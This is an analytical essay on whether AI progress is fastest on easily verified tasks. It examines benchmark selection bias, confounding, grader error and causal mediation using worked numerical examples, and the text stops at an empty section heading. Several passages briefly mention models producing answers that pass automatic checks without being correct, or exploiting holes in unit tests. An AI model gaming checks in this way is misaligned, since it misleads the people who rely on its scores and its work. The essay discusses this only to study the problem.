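# Benchmark selection bias and the claim that AI improves fastest on checkable tasks

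## The claim that checkable tasks improve fastest, and why its evidence is in doubt

The verifiability thesis is the claim that AI improves faster on some tasks because they are more verifiable. Verifiability means how cheaply, quickly and reliably someone can judge the quality of finished work. It takes a second to find out whether a key opens a lock, but it may take twenty years to find out whether a city's transport plan was good, and people will still argue about it. Most work falls somewhere between, so "checkable task" and "hard-to-check task" are shorthand for high and low positions on one scale. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a model of how much human effort AI-assisted work still needs, runs that scale from 0 to 1.

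People often use the claim that AI improves fastest on checkable tasks to explain why AI systems do so well at programming and mathematics and less well elsewhere, and to guess which jobs automation will affect next. Most of the evidence for the claim comes from benchmark scores, which is a problem because people usually build benchmarks only for tasks that are easy to check.

### Benchmarks, graders and verifiable rewards

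A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. HumanEval, for years the standard coding benchmark, consists of short programming problems. The model writes a program for each problem, and an automatic grader, which scores outputs without human judgement, checks whether the program works.

Suppose the problem is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. Unit tests grade the function by running it on a few lists and comparing its answers with the right ones, which are 2 for [3, 1, 2] and 2.5 for [4, 1, 3, 2]. A function that takes the middle entry without sorting returns 1 for the first list and fails. The tests run in milliseconds, but if none of them includes an empty list, a function that crashes on empty lists can still pass.

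Now suppose the task is an essay on whether cities should charge drivers to enter the centre. A program can count the words and check the spelling, but someone has to read the thing to find out whether the argument is any good, and a second reader may disagree with the first. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proves a version of this. The paper defines a task's reliability ceiling $R^*$ as the share of the uncertainty about the target output that the prompt resolves, and splits the shortfall in two:

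$$1 - R^* = \delta_r + \delta_u$$

Here $\delta_r$ is what extra context could settle (the newspaper's house style, say) and $\delta_u$ is what depends on the reader and has no fixed answer. Wherever $\delta_u$ is above zero, no fixed pass-or-fail checker that sees only the prompt and the output can be right every time. A checker can accept several good essays on one question, but it can't be right for every reader when readers differ on which essays are good. Majumdar's "verifiable" differs from the everyday sense because it concerns whether a right answer exists, not how much work it takes to check. A long mathematical proof is either valid or not, but may still take referees a year to check.

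Graders do a second job besides scoring benchmarks, which is to train models. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on open methods for refining language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and those predictions serve as the score. The newer method puts a checking program in the reward model's place. The model attempts a problem many times, the program marks each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In symbols, following *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) with the sign turned round, training looks for the model settings $\theta$ that maximise

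$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[v(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $x$ is a problem, $y$ is an attempt by the model $\pi_\theta$, and $v(x,y)$ is 1 if the attempt passes and 0 if it fails. The last term is a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The guide's list of suitable domains runs to mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions with a database behind them, and games. Essays are not on it.

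So the unit tests for the median function could produce either a leaderboard score or a training reward. Most of the difficulty discussed below comes from this dual use.

### Wei's law

The best-known statement of the thesis dates from July 2025. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, a short essay by an AI researcher who had built benchmarks himself, starts from the observation that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve and a moment to verify. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, and a new diet is far easier to propose than to test. Wei's law is that training an AI on a task gets easier in proportion to the task's verifiability, with the corollary that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five properties, which look like this for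 the two tasks above:

| Property | What it requires | The median function | The essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Readers disagree |
| Speed | Checking one solution takes seconds | Milliseconds | Minutes to read, hours to fact-check |
| Scale | Many solutions can go through the check at once | As many as there are processors | As many as there are readers |
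| Low noise | The verdict tracks real quality closely | Good, if the tests cover odd cases | One essay can get two different marks |
| Continuous reward | Ranking solutions to the same problem is easy | Weak, since a test suite mostly gives pass or fail | Fair, since a reader can often say which of two essays is better |

The last row is a little surprising, and Wei concedes that most benchmarks lack this property. He answers that averaging pass-or-fail marks over many problems still gives a smooth score.

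In *Verifiability* (November 2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that a system can practise a task if its environment is resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (an automatic process scores each attempt). He said such tasks "progress rapidly", while creative and strategic work lags.

Wei's claim is about how easy training is, which makes it slightly different from Karpathy's. In another version of the essay, which appears alongside *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Wei calls the law a rule and adds that it does not cover how long an AI would take to solve a problem. He is comparing it with a question in computer science about computing time, so it would be unfair to put too much weight on the remark. Still, AI can be easier to train on one task than another without improving faster at it from year to year, for instance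 if developers never train on the easier task. The verifiability thesis is about the speed of improvement, so it is closer to Karpathy's claim.

Neural networks learn through gradient steps, small adjustments to the model's internal numbers that make rewarded outputs slightly more likely. Wei argues that checking matters because a good grader allows many of these steps and provides a lot of signal for each. In an invented but realistic example, a test suite that takes one second per program can mark 86,400 attempts a day on one processor, while a person who takes fifteen minutes per essay can mark 32 in an eight-hour day. The volume matters because a model may rarely succeed at first. If it solves a problem in 2% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. A grader can pick out the correct attempts for training to reinforce. Without one,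 the two correct attempts expected on average would be mixed in with 98 wrong ones that may look just as plausible.

The reward signal also matters. When readers disagree, the same essay earns different rewards depending on who marks it, so part of each gradient step follows the marker's taste. In Majumdar's formal version of this point, subjective disagreement adds noise to the reward in proportion to $\delta_u$, and there is no noise from that source when readers agree. Programs that check answers also make errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* lists only one failure mode, in which a model finds answers that pass the check without being correct. This understates the problem, because automatic graders also reject correct answers, as Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. They had to build corrections for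 errors in both directions.

This account of training is persuasive and doesn't depend on any leaderboard, but it leaves the size of the effect open. Developers can also improve a model's essays through human feedback, imitation of good writing, and generalisation from other training. Karpathy is sceptical of these methods (for unverifiable tasks, he describes the hope of generalisation as "fingers crossed"), but how much they help is an empirical question.

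### The trouble with the benchmark argument

Wei writes that the law isn't hard to believe, because most of the benchmarks AI researchers have proposed are easy to verify and models have now solved them. In the next sentence he observes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet his first four criteria, and that benchmarks that fail them "would struggle to become popular".

That second remark undoes the first. The thesis compares two groups of tasks, so testing it takes progress on checkable tasks and progress on hard-to-check ones. Popular benchmarks supply plenty of the former and, on Wei's own account, almost none of the latter. A record like this would look the same if AI had improved at essays just as fast as at code, because hardly anyone would have been keeping score on the essays. It's a bit like concluding that tall people make better basketball players from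 a study of professional teams: nearly everyone in the sample is tall, and the short players who might have been just as good never got a contract. (Height probably does help! The rosters just aren't the way to find out how much.)

Wei had described the filter in an earlier essay, *Successful language model evals*. He argues that a benchmark catches on if it has a single-number score, takes little work to run and has extremely correct grading, since a researcher who disagrees with the grading of one answer may dismiss the whole benchmark. He notes that the popular ones use multiple choice, a check on a number, or unit tests. These criteria are sensible for making a useful benchmark, but they also tend to exclude tasks that are hard to check.

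Building a benchmark can also make a task easier to check. Wei's 2025 essay emphasizes that people can improve verifiability by doing work in advance. A competition maths problem becomes trivial to check once someone has written the answer key, and a quick test run can replace tedious code review once someone has written good tests. Benchmark builders do this work, so some of the tasks in the record are checkable because they have a benchmark. It is therefore hard to argue that their checkability came first and drove the progress.

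The factual premise is also weaker than it sounds. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks for saturation, the point at which scores no longer separate the best models. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best score by its statistical noise to get a ratio $R$, then took $\exp(-R^2)$, which approaches 1 as the leading scores converge. On this index, 29 of the 60 showed high or very high saturation, which is about half, whereas Wei says "most". The count will have changed since then because models have kept improving, but a saturated benchmark still isn't necessarily a solved one, since models can also converge on a low score.

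The same study found no meaningful difference in saturation between 28 benchmarks with closed answers, such as multiple choice, and 31 with open-ended ones. This doesn't supply the missing comparison, because open-ended answers can also be checkable (the median function is one example), and Akhtar and colleagues had excluded benchmarks with ambiguous scoring before they compared the two groups.

Majumdar compares writing benchmarks with others. Among benchmarks where the top models had similar scores, the maths ones all had near-perfect best scores, while most of the writing ones had stalled well below the maximum. Majumdar takes this as a sign that subjective tasks have a lower ceiling. They may, but 80% on a marking scheme for stories isn't comparable to 80% of maths problems solved, and a best score at one moment doesn't show how fast models are improving, which is what the thesis is about.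 Errors in the answer key can also cause a plateau. Majumdar's examples of ambiguous benchmarks stuck at a low score include Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with reference answers. Wei had stopped using it because, when GPT-4's answer was marked wrong, the mistake was more likely to be in the reference answer.

### Confounds, selection bias, and two separate questions

A confound can distort a comparison like this. It is a third factor that goes along with the supposed cause and also affects the result, so its effect can be mistaken for the cause's. In a sample studied by Akhtar and colleagues, English-only benchmarks were more often saturated than multilingual ones, which suggests that adding languages makes a benchmark last longer. But the multilingual benchmarks were also newer, with an average age of 32.9 months compared with 48.9 for the English-only ones. Older benchmarks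 tend to be more saturated, and age accounted for most of the multilingual benchmarks' apparent advantage.

With verifiability the obvious candidate is developers' attention. Karpathy himself has raised it: in a 2026 talk that Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, quotes, he described users as at the mercy of whatever the labs "happen to put into the mix". If companies pour effort into code because customers pay for code, coding will improve quickly, and the ease of checking it will get some credit it hasn't earned. (If they pour in effort because code is easy to check, the credit is fair. Telling these apart is hard.)

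Selection bias is the distortion that arises when the way cases get into a sample depends on the things under study. Filtering tasks by verifiability alone would leave hard-to-check tasks out of the record. The distortion is worse if progress also affects which tasks stay in it. In his earlier essay, Wei writes that language models got good at summarisation and translation faster than researchers could develop good evaluations, "and so we stopped measuring those tasks". This is one person's recollection, given without data. If he is right, two hard-to-score tasks dropped out of the record because models improved at them faster than evaluations could be developed. Checkable benchmarks also fall out of use after rapid gains, as the language-understanding test GLUE did, but by then their gains have been recorded.

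The thesis could still be true despite these doubts. It says that AI improves faster on some tasks because they are checkable, which is a claim about underlying progress, the rise in what systems can do across a whole class of tasks. Benchmarks record measured progress, the rise in reported scores. The training explanation could be right even if the benchmark record is no evidence for it. Leaderboards could also show a strong correlation between checkability and improvement when there is no real difference in speed. A fair test needs hard-to-check tasks that were included for some reason other than how easy they were to score, and a rating of their verifiability that doesn't come from the benchmark.

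## How selection could produce the pattern: a causal model with numbers

A filter on tasks can invent a difference in speed, exaggerate a real one or hide it, depending on what the filter responds to. A small causal model is enough to tell these cases apart. Imagine a complete list of the tasks people do at work, with five entries for each:

- $V$ is the task's verifiability. The examples below use just two values, checkable ($V=1$) and hard-to-check ($V=0$).
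- $G$ is the underlying gain, the number of percentage points by which AI systems got better at the task over some period, say two years.
- $B$ is 1 if the task has a benchmark with published scores at both ends of the period, and 0 otherwise.
- $E$ is optimisation effort, meaning the data, compute and engineering that developers spent on getting better at the task.
- $M$ is the measured gain, which equals $G$ plus the grader's error.

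A reader of leaderboards sees $M$, and only for tasks where $B=1$. Nobody sees $G$.

### The arrows

In a causal diagram, an arrow from X to Y means that changing X would change Y. The model has an arrow from $V$ to $B$ because an easy, reliable check makes a benchmark simpler to build and, on Wei's account, more likely to catch on. The arrow from $B$ to $E$ is there because benchmarks attract developers. Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Than the Task*, write that once something can be measured, labs can "hill-climb on it", trying small changes and keeping the ones that raise the score. The arrow from $E$ to $G$ means that this effort leads to improvement. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that benchmark goals often become achievable through sustained optimisation. It also suggests that AI systems may still be bad at learning continually over long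 periods partly because nobody has a strong benchmark for it.

The remaining arrow runs straight from $V$ to $G$. It stands for the training argument, that a good grader provides more learning signal whether or not anyone publishes a leaderboard. Wei offers AlphaEvolve as an example, a Google system that guesses solutions, checks them and keeps improving on the good ones. A typical problem for it is to find the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side one. That is a single open problem and not a set of tasks for comparing models, so success there owes little to a leaderboard. (It also isn't progress on a whole class of tasks, so it shows that the arrow exists but not how strong it is.)

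Developers may also put effort into checkable tasks that have no public benchmark, because training works well on them. The direct arrow in the model includes this effort, since it would happen without any benchmark.

### What the observed gap adds up to

Write $\bar G_1$ for the average underlying gain over all checkable tasks and $\bar G_0$ for the average over all hard-to-check ones. The true gap is $\bar G_1 - \bar G_0$. Leaderboards give the average measured gain over tasks with benchmarks, $\bar M_1$ and $\bar M_0$, which can differ from the true averages for two reasons. The tasks with benchmarks may have improved faster or slower than the rest of their group, by an amount $s$, and the grader may have got their gains wrong, by an average amount $e$. So for each group

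$$\bar M_v = \bar G_v + s_v + e_v$$

and subtracting one group from the other gives

$$\underbrace{\bar M_1-\bar M_0}_{\text{observed gap}} = \underbrace{\bar G_1-\bar G_0}_{\text{true gap}} + \underbrace{s_1-s_0}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{e_1-e_0}_{\text{grader error}}$$

This is bookkeeping and holds for any data whatever. The useful part is that both distortions enter as differences between the groups.

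Statisticians have a formula for $s$, because it is the same error that a survey makes when the people who answer aren't typical. *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (2018) gives it as

$$s_v = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_v(B,G)}{f_v}$$

where $f_v$ is the share of the group's tasks that have a benchmark. The covariance on top is positive if fast-improving tasks are more likely than slow ones to have a benchmark, and zero if the two are equally likely.

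### A gap from nothing

Suppose there are 500 checkable tasks and 500 hard-to-check ones. In each group, half the tasks gain 20 points and half gain nothing, so the true average gain is 10 points in both. Assume also that the graders make no errors and, for now, that having a benchmark doesn't affect how much a task gains.

Among the checkable tasks, 200 of the fast ones and 50 of the slow ones have benchmarks, so the published average is $(200 \times 20 + 50 \times 0)/250 = 16$. Among the hard-to-check tasks, 25 fast and 25 slow ones have benchmarks, so the published average is $(25 \times 20 + 25 \times 0)/50 = 10$. A reader of the leaderboards would conclude that AI is improving six points faster on checkable tasks. The formula gives the same gap. For the checkable tasks, the covariance is 3 and the coverage is 0.5, which gives $3/0.5 = 6$. For the hard-to-check tasks, the covariance is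 0, which gives 0.

A benchmark's existence can depend on progress that hasn't happened yet, because researchers can guess which problems models will soon get better at. $B$ also requires published scores at both the start and the end of the period. If developers leave out benchmarks on which a new model didn't improve, or stop running ones whose scores have gone flat, the record ends up with too many fast-improving tasks.

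The false gap comes entirely from the easy-to-check group, where benchmarks went mostly to fast tasks. The hard-to-check group's average came out right, even though that group has a fifth as many benchmarks. Having few benchmarks does make an estimate noisy. The average of 50 tasks picked at random from the 500 would typically miss the truth by about 1.3 points, compared with a bit under half a point for 250 tasks. But these errors go in both directions, so they don't consistently widen or narrow the gap.

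The usual check for noise can't detect this selection effect. A researcher who treated the benchmarks as random samples would calculate a standard error of about 1.5 points, see that the gap is four times as large, and correctly rule out chance. But the gap would still come from how the benchmarks were selected rather than from a real difference.

### When selection cancels and when it doesn't

Thin coverage is only harmless if the benchmarks are typical of their group. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a comment on surveys of COVID-19 vaccination, uses a version of the same formula that Meng published in 2018:

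$$s = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between having a benchmark and improving quickly, and $\sigma$ is the spread of the gains, which is 10 points in the example. For a given correlation, the error grows as the share of tasks with benchmarks shrinks. When half the tasks are covered, the square root is 1, and the checkable group's correlation of 0.6 produces the 6-point error. When a tenth are covered, the square root is 3, so a correlation of only 0.2 produces the same error.

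The table keeps the checkable benchmarks as they were, with an average of 16, and changes only which 50 hard-to-check tasks have benchmarks. The true gap is zero in every row.

| Hard-to-check benchmarks | Their average gain | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|
| 25 fast, 25 slow | 10 | 6 |
| 40 fast, 10 slow | 16 | 0 |
| 10 fast, 40 slow | 4 | 12 |

With 40 fast tasks and 10 slow ones, both averages are six points too high, so the gap between them is still correct. Selection on the gain therefore creates a false gap only if it differs between the groups. In the row with 10 fast tasks, hard-to-check tasks have dropped out of the record, as Wei recalls happening with summarisation and translation, and the false gap doubles.

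Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025) make the condition exact in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*. A collider is a variable that two others affect, such as $B$ if checkability and progress both influence which tasks have benchmarks. Looking only at cases with one value of a collider can distort the link between its causes. They express this distortion in odds ratios. In the original example, a fast checkable task is four times as likely as a slow one to have a benchmark (80% against 20%), while fast and slow hard-to-check tasks are equally likely to have one (10% each). The distortion is 4 divided by 1, so the odds ratio between being checkable and improving quickly rises from its true value of 1 to 4 among benchmarked tasks. If the hard-to-check benchmarks were instead 40 fast and 10 slow, fast tasks would be four times as likely as slow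 ones to have a benchmark in both groups, and the odds ratio would stay at 1.

That result doesn't carry over to averages when the two groups really differ. Suppose 400 of the 500 checkable tasks are fast, but only 250 of the 500 hard-to-check ones are, so the true averages are 16 and 10. Let fast tasks again be four times as likely as slow ones to have a benchmark in both groups. The published averages are then about 18.8 and 16. Selection has cut a real gap of 6 points to 2.8, because the checkable average was closer to the maximum gain of 20 and selection could raise it less. So a badly selected benchmark record doesn't necessarily favor the verifiability thesis.

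Giving more weight to the scarce benchmarks would not correct the averages. In the original example, each checkable benchmark could stand for two tasks and each hard-to-check one for ten, which restores the groups to 500 each. The averages stay at 16 and 10 because the reweighting doesn't change the mix of fast and slow tasks within each group. The weights that would work are 1.25 for a fast checkable benchmark and 5 for a slow checkable one, but finding them requires knowing how fast the tasks without benchmarks improved. Gkatzionis and colleagues give a similar warning about standard corrections that ignore how the two causes combine. Statisticians could compare the vaccination surveys with official figures from the Centers for Disease Control, but there are no such figures for AI progress.

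The six-point gap is false as a measure of how checkability affects improvement, but it can correctly measure how checkability affects published gains. *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias* (Mathur and Shpitser, 2024) considers a company that offers flexible working to reduce sick days. The scheme may affect who stays at the company as well as people's health, so sick days among current employees can change even if nobody's health does. Similarly, making a task checkable can change whether it has a benchmark. If a coin toss had decided which of the 1,000 tasks were checkable, making all of them checkable rather than none would raise the average published gain by six points, even though no task would improve any faster. Mathur and Shpitser call this kind of difference a "net treatment difference" and separate it from the average effect on a fixed set of cases, which here is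 zero. A forecaster could use the six points to predict leaderboards, but not to plan which jobs to automate.

### Errors in the grading

The grader term works a little differently because the error in a gain is the difference between the errors in two scores. If unit tests overstate both the early and late scores by 5 points, the measured gain is correct. If they overstate the early score by 5 points and the late score by 12, perhaps because newer models are better at exploiting holes in the tests, the measured gain is 7 points too high.

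On hard-to-check tasks, grading errors could instead understate progress. The LessWrong post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes an experiment that models in 2023 couldn't come close to coding correctly. Each generation got further, but a grader that checked only whether the model had reproduced the whole experiment would have recorded no progress. The post suggests that abilities like coming up with research ideas may also be improving unnoticed. It doesn't show that this is happening, and its own example is a coding task, so graders can miss partial progress on checkable tasks too. Still, if grading errors added 7 points to the measured gain on checkable tasks and subtracted 3 from the gain on hard-to-check tasks, they would create a 10-point gap even without selection.

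### Overstating general progress

A separate error leaves the gap between the groups alone and spoils the overall average. Suppose AI really does improve faster on checkable tasks, by 20 points against 5, and benchmarks measure both gains perfectly. If 90% of benchmarks are checkable but only 30% of real work is, then

$$0.9 \times 20 + 0.1 \times 5 = 18.5 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 0.3 \times 20 + 0.7 \times 5 = 9.5$$

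The benchmark average shows almost twice the progress that people would see across their work. The excess of 9 points is the difference in the mix (0.6) multiplied by the gap (15), so it grows with the true gap and is zero if there is no gap. A critic therefore can't blame this kind of lopsided mix for exaggerating AI progress and also claim that AI improves equally fast on both kinds of task.

Reweighting fixes this one if someone knows what share of real work is checkable. The people who build overall measures of AI ability are aware of the problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one capability score per model, and acknowledges that its set is probably skewed towards mathematics and reasoning and that benchmarks are "far from covering the full spectrum of economically useful tasks". *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, from the research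 organisation Epoch AI, likewise says that most benchmarking has dealt with fairly narrow tasks such as fixing bugs and solving maths problems.

The mix of tasks in benchmarks can also be unrepresentative in ways unrelated to checking. Barres and colleagues describe an employee who must settle people's official start dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the hard part is reconciling a handbook, a merger agreement and the memories of former staff, some of which conflict. Fewer than a quarter of the prominent benchmarks they examined claim to include any organisational difficulty of this kind. (Two of the four researchers work at Mercor, which sells data for training and testing AI, so they stand to gain if there is more to measure.) If progress on such work is slower, benchmark averages will overstate progress even with the right share of checkable tasks.

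### Artefacts, attention and the direct effect

So far a benchmark has only recorded progress. In the full model it also causes some, by attracting effort. Suppose gains over two years depend on checkability and attention as follows (the numbers are again invented):

| | No benchmark, little effort | Benchmark, much effort |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-to-check task | 5 | 10 |
| Checkable task | 7 | 20 |

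If all the checkable tasks have benchmarks and almost none of the hard-to-check ones do, the typical gain is 20 on checkable tasks and 5 on hard-to-check ones. This gap of 15 is real, unlike the artefact in the 1,000-task example, where the scores showed a gap with no matching gap in what the systems could do. Here the systems did improve more on checkable tasks, and people who use them for that work would notice. Part of the improvement came from the attention that benchmarks attract, along the path from $V$ to $B$ to $E$ to $G$.

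In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2013) provides terms for dividing up such a gap. The total effect is 15 points. The natural direct effect is the change in a hard-to-check task's gain if the task became checkable but still had no benchmark. The gain would rise from 5 to 7, an effect of 2. The natural indirect effect is the change if the task stayed hard to check but got the attention that a checkable one would have attracted. The gain would rise from 5 to 10, an effect of 5.

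Those add up to 7 of the 15 points. The other 8 appear only when a good grader is combined with a lot of effort. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019), a guide to these methods, says people usually want to know how much of an effect went through the middle variable and how much did not. Here that question has no single answer. Pearl gives a more extreme example, in which a drug works only with aspirin and a patient takes aspirin only when given the drug. The drug's natural direct effect is zero, because without the drug the patient takes no aspirin, but it would be wrong to call the drug useless. Verifiability could be similar, since a perfect grader does nothing for a task that nobody trains on.

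The attention path supports a broad version of the verifiability thesis, in which AI improves faster on checkable tasks because they are checkable, even if that is because they get benchmarks and benchmarks get attention. It weakens the narrower version, in which hard-to-check tasks lag because models learn less from each attempt at them. Wei's law is about ease of training, so it depends on the direct effect. Karpathy's November 2025 post, quoted in Willison (2025), also calls verifiability the "most predictive feature" of the new way of programming. That could be true without a direct effect, as long as developers keep choosing tasks the way they do now.

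Which version is right matters to anyone who wants AI to get better at, say, writing care plans for elderly patients. If progress depends mostly on attention, a respected benchmark graded by nurses could lead developers to work on the task, even if each score is expensive to produce. If the direct effect dominates, the same effort could produce much less improvement. In the table, a hard-to-check task with a benchmark gains 10 points, twice what it gained before and half what a checkable task gains.

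Direct effects also tend to travel better. Pearl's example is a contraceptive pill suspected of causing blood clots. Pregnancy causes clots too, so by preventing pregnancies the pill also prevents some clots, and its total effect depends on how many women would otherwise have become pregnant. The pill's direct effect on the blood is the same everywhere. A company that trains a model in private on its own insurance claims could likewise benefit from a good grader, but it would miss whatever part of the effect depends on rivals competing over a public leaderboard. (In the table the direct effect is 2 points with little effort and 10 with a lot, so the company would still have to put in the work.)

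Benchmark scores are a poor measure of the attention effect because they cover only the right-hand column of the table. The gains there are 20 and 10, so the observed gap is 10 points although the true gap is 15. *Not always towards the null*, a paper on this type of error, calls it overadjustment. Comparing only tasks that have benchmarks holds the middle variable (whether a task has a benchmark) fixed, which blocks the effect that runs through it. If checkability had no direct effect and both rows were 5 and 10, the true gap would be 5, but leaderboards would show no gap. So checkable tasks having more benchmarks to attract effort cannot alone explain why they look faster on leaderboards. Attention widens the observed gap only if a checkable benchmark attracts more effort than a hard-to-check one.

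That seems likely, because some benchmarks are far more popular than others. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) cites reports of companies spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with exact answers. Such effort can also raise $M$ without raising $G$. The same paper notes that models with supposedly superhuman scores on question-answering leaderboards often fail badly on unfamiliar inputs. To the extent that developers have only got better at the test, the extra points count as grader error and the gap is an artefact.

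### Common causes

Even if AI does improve faster on checkable tasks, verifiability may not be the cause, because a confound could make tasks easier to check, more likely to have a benchmark and faster to improve. Programming has at least three possible confounds. Code is already digital, and public code often comes with tests that someone wrote for other reasons, so the same files supply both training data and a grader. Programming is also commercially valuable, so there is money both for developers to work on it and for making its outputs checkable. And AI researchers write code themselves, so they know which problems are interesting and can tell when an answer is wrong. We don't know how much each of these matters.

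Suppose AI progress on a task depends only on how much digital data the task has. Tasks with plenty of data gain 20 points and all others gain nothing, however easy they are to check. If 80% of checkable tasks and 30% of hard-to-check tasks have plenty of data, checkable tasks gain 16 points on average and hard-to-check tasks gain 6. This 10-point gap would appear even in a perfect survey of all work, but making a task easier to check wouldn't speed up AI progress on it. Comparing only tasks with plenty of data would reveal this, since both kinds would gain 20 points.

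Epidemiologists often have to deal with confounding, selection bias and measurement error together. In *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference*, Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when researchers correct for only one of them. They simulated 1,000 datasets with all three biases, in which breastfeeding roughly halved the risk of childhood asthma (a true risk ratio of 0.51). With no correction, the average estimate corresponded to a ratio of about 0.73. Correcting only for misreported asthma raised it to about 13, which would make breastfeeding a major cause of the disease. Correcting for all three biases together brought it back to 0.50.

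Benchmarks could go wrong in the same way. In the example where selection cut a real gap of 6 points to 2.8, lenient grading of checkable tasks might have added 3 points. The observed gap would then have been 5.8, close to the real gap only by luck, and replacing the automatic graders with careful experts would have made the estimate worse.

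## Which tasks get benchmarks and which scores get reported

A task can affect people's picture of AI progress only if someone builds a benchmark for it, researchers keep using the benchmark long enough to see scores change, and someone publishes the scores. Fixing a bug in an open-source program and reviewing a shop lease for the tenant are both jobs that people do entirely on a computer. The bug and its tests are already public, so a researcher can turn them into a benchmark item fairly quickly. But the lease is confidential, two solicitors may disagree about which clauses to challenge, and a law firm that built a test from its old files might never release it.

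As in the causal model, these filters create a false gap only if they select for fast-improving tasks more strongly in one group than in the other. So what each filter selects for matters, as well as how much it lets through.

### Building a benchmark

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, measured which work tasks get benchmarks. They collected 43 benchmarks for AI agents (systems that carry out a task in many steps, for instance by clicking through a website) and mapped the 72,342 tasks in them onto O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks. The mapping covers 1,016 occupations in 23 job families, along with 41 skills such as "getting information". Wang and colleagues added employment and pay figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and had a language model label each occupation's tasks as digital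 or physical.

To classify a benchmark task, the researchers gave GPT-5 its instructions and the full list of job families and skills, and asked for every entry that applied. Because some benchmarks consist of thousands of similar tasks (WebShop has 12,251 shopping errands), they took tasks from each benchmark five at a time and stopped when new batches added almost nothing to the range of work covered. This reduced the number of tasks from 72,342 to 10,288. GPT-5 found a valid job family for 91.2% of these and a valid skill for 95.5%.

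People then checked a sample of GPT-5's judgements. According to the paper's main text, two annotators checked 90 tasks and agreed with GPT-5 about 91% of the time for job families and 89% for skills. According to an appendix, three graduate students checked 20 tasks from each benchmark, with 92% and 93% agreement. It isn't clear how to reconcile the two accounts, but the error rate is around one in ten in both.

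Computing and mathematics, which here mostly means programming, has by far the most benchmark tasks and only 7.6% of US employment. Other families do most of their work on computers too and hardly appear:

| Job family | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The last column is a share of 19,179 examples, although the sample has only 10,288 tasks. Each task was probably counted once for each family it belongs to, since 77.1% of the tasks fell into more than one. If so, legal work has about 58 entries.

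Labelling errors can't explain a skew of this size. Even if one in every hundred examples were legal work that GPT-5 had labelled as something else, legal's share would rise only from 0.3% to 1.3%. Some tasks do fit more than one category, though. Wang and colleagues mention a request to build a music recommendation system, which could count as media work or as programming. Because agents do everything through software, the computing family may include some tasks that people in other jobs would consider theirs.

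The restriction to agent benchmarks matters more. Wang and colleagues left out tests made of single questions, and they say in their appendix that many of the neglected fields already have plenty of those. A multiple-choice question about lease law would not be counted, but a task that required an agent to open the lease, find the problem clauses and redraft them would be. The skew therefore applies to tests of extended work, not to all tests of language models.

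### Convenience, or something else?

Wang and colleagues attribute the skew to "methodological convenience". They argue that benchmark builders favour fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to verify, which agrees with Wei's account of why benchmarks catch on. Convenience certainly affects what goes into a benchmark once someone has decided to build it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Bean and colleagues, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. According to a summary in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), 27% of them relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever items are easy to get.

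But Wang and colleagues never scored the verifiability of any task. They observed that programming is over-represented, and programming is easy to check, but as noted earlier, it is also familiar to the computer scientists who build most benchmarks, commercially valuable and well supplied with public material. Each of these would lead us to expect much the same skew even if ease of checking had no effect.

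The figures contain a few hints about which explanation is right. Much of engineering is fairly checkable, since a program can test whether a beam will carry its load or a part fits its housing. If ease of checking were the main driver, engineering ought to do a lot better than law, but both have under 1% of the examples. That suits the familiarity explanation. (Engineers also produce drawings and site plans that are harder to check, so I wouldn't call it decisive.)

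Wang and colleagues multiplied each occupation's salary by its number of workers and found that management is one of the occupation families with the highest total pay, but also one of the most neglected in benchmarks. Benchmark builders evidently don't choose tasks by total pay. They may still follow demand for AI products, which can differ from total pay because a company can spend heavily on managers without wanting software to replace them.

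Comparing tasks within each family would better separate the explanations. In law, for example, finding the deadline for an appeal is a checkable task, while deciding whether to settle is not. If ease of checking drives selection, the first kind of task should have more benchmarks than the second. Familiarity with programming would not produce this difference, since computer scientists know little about either kind.

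### Staying in use

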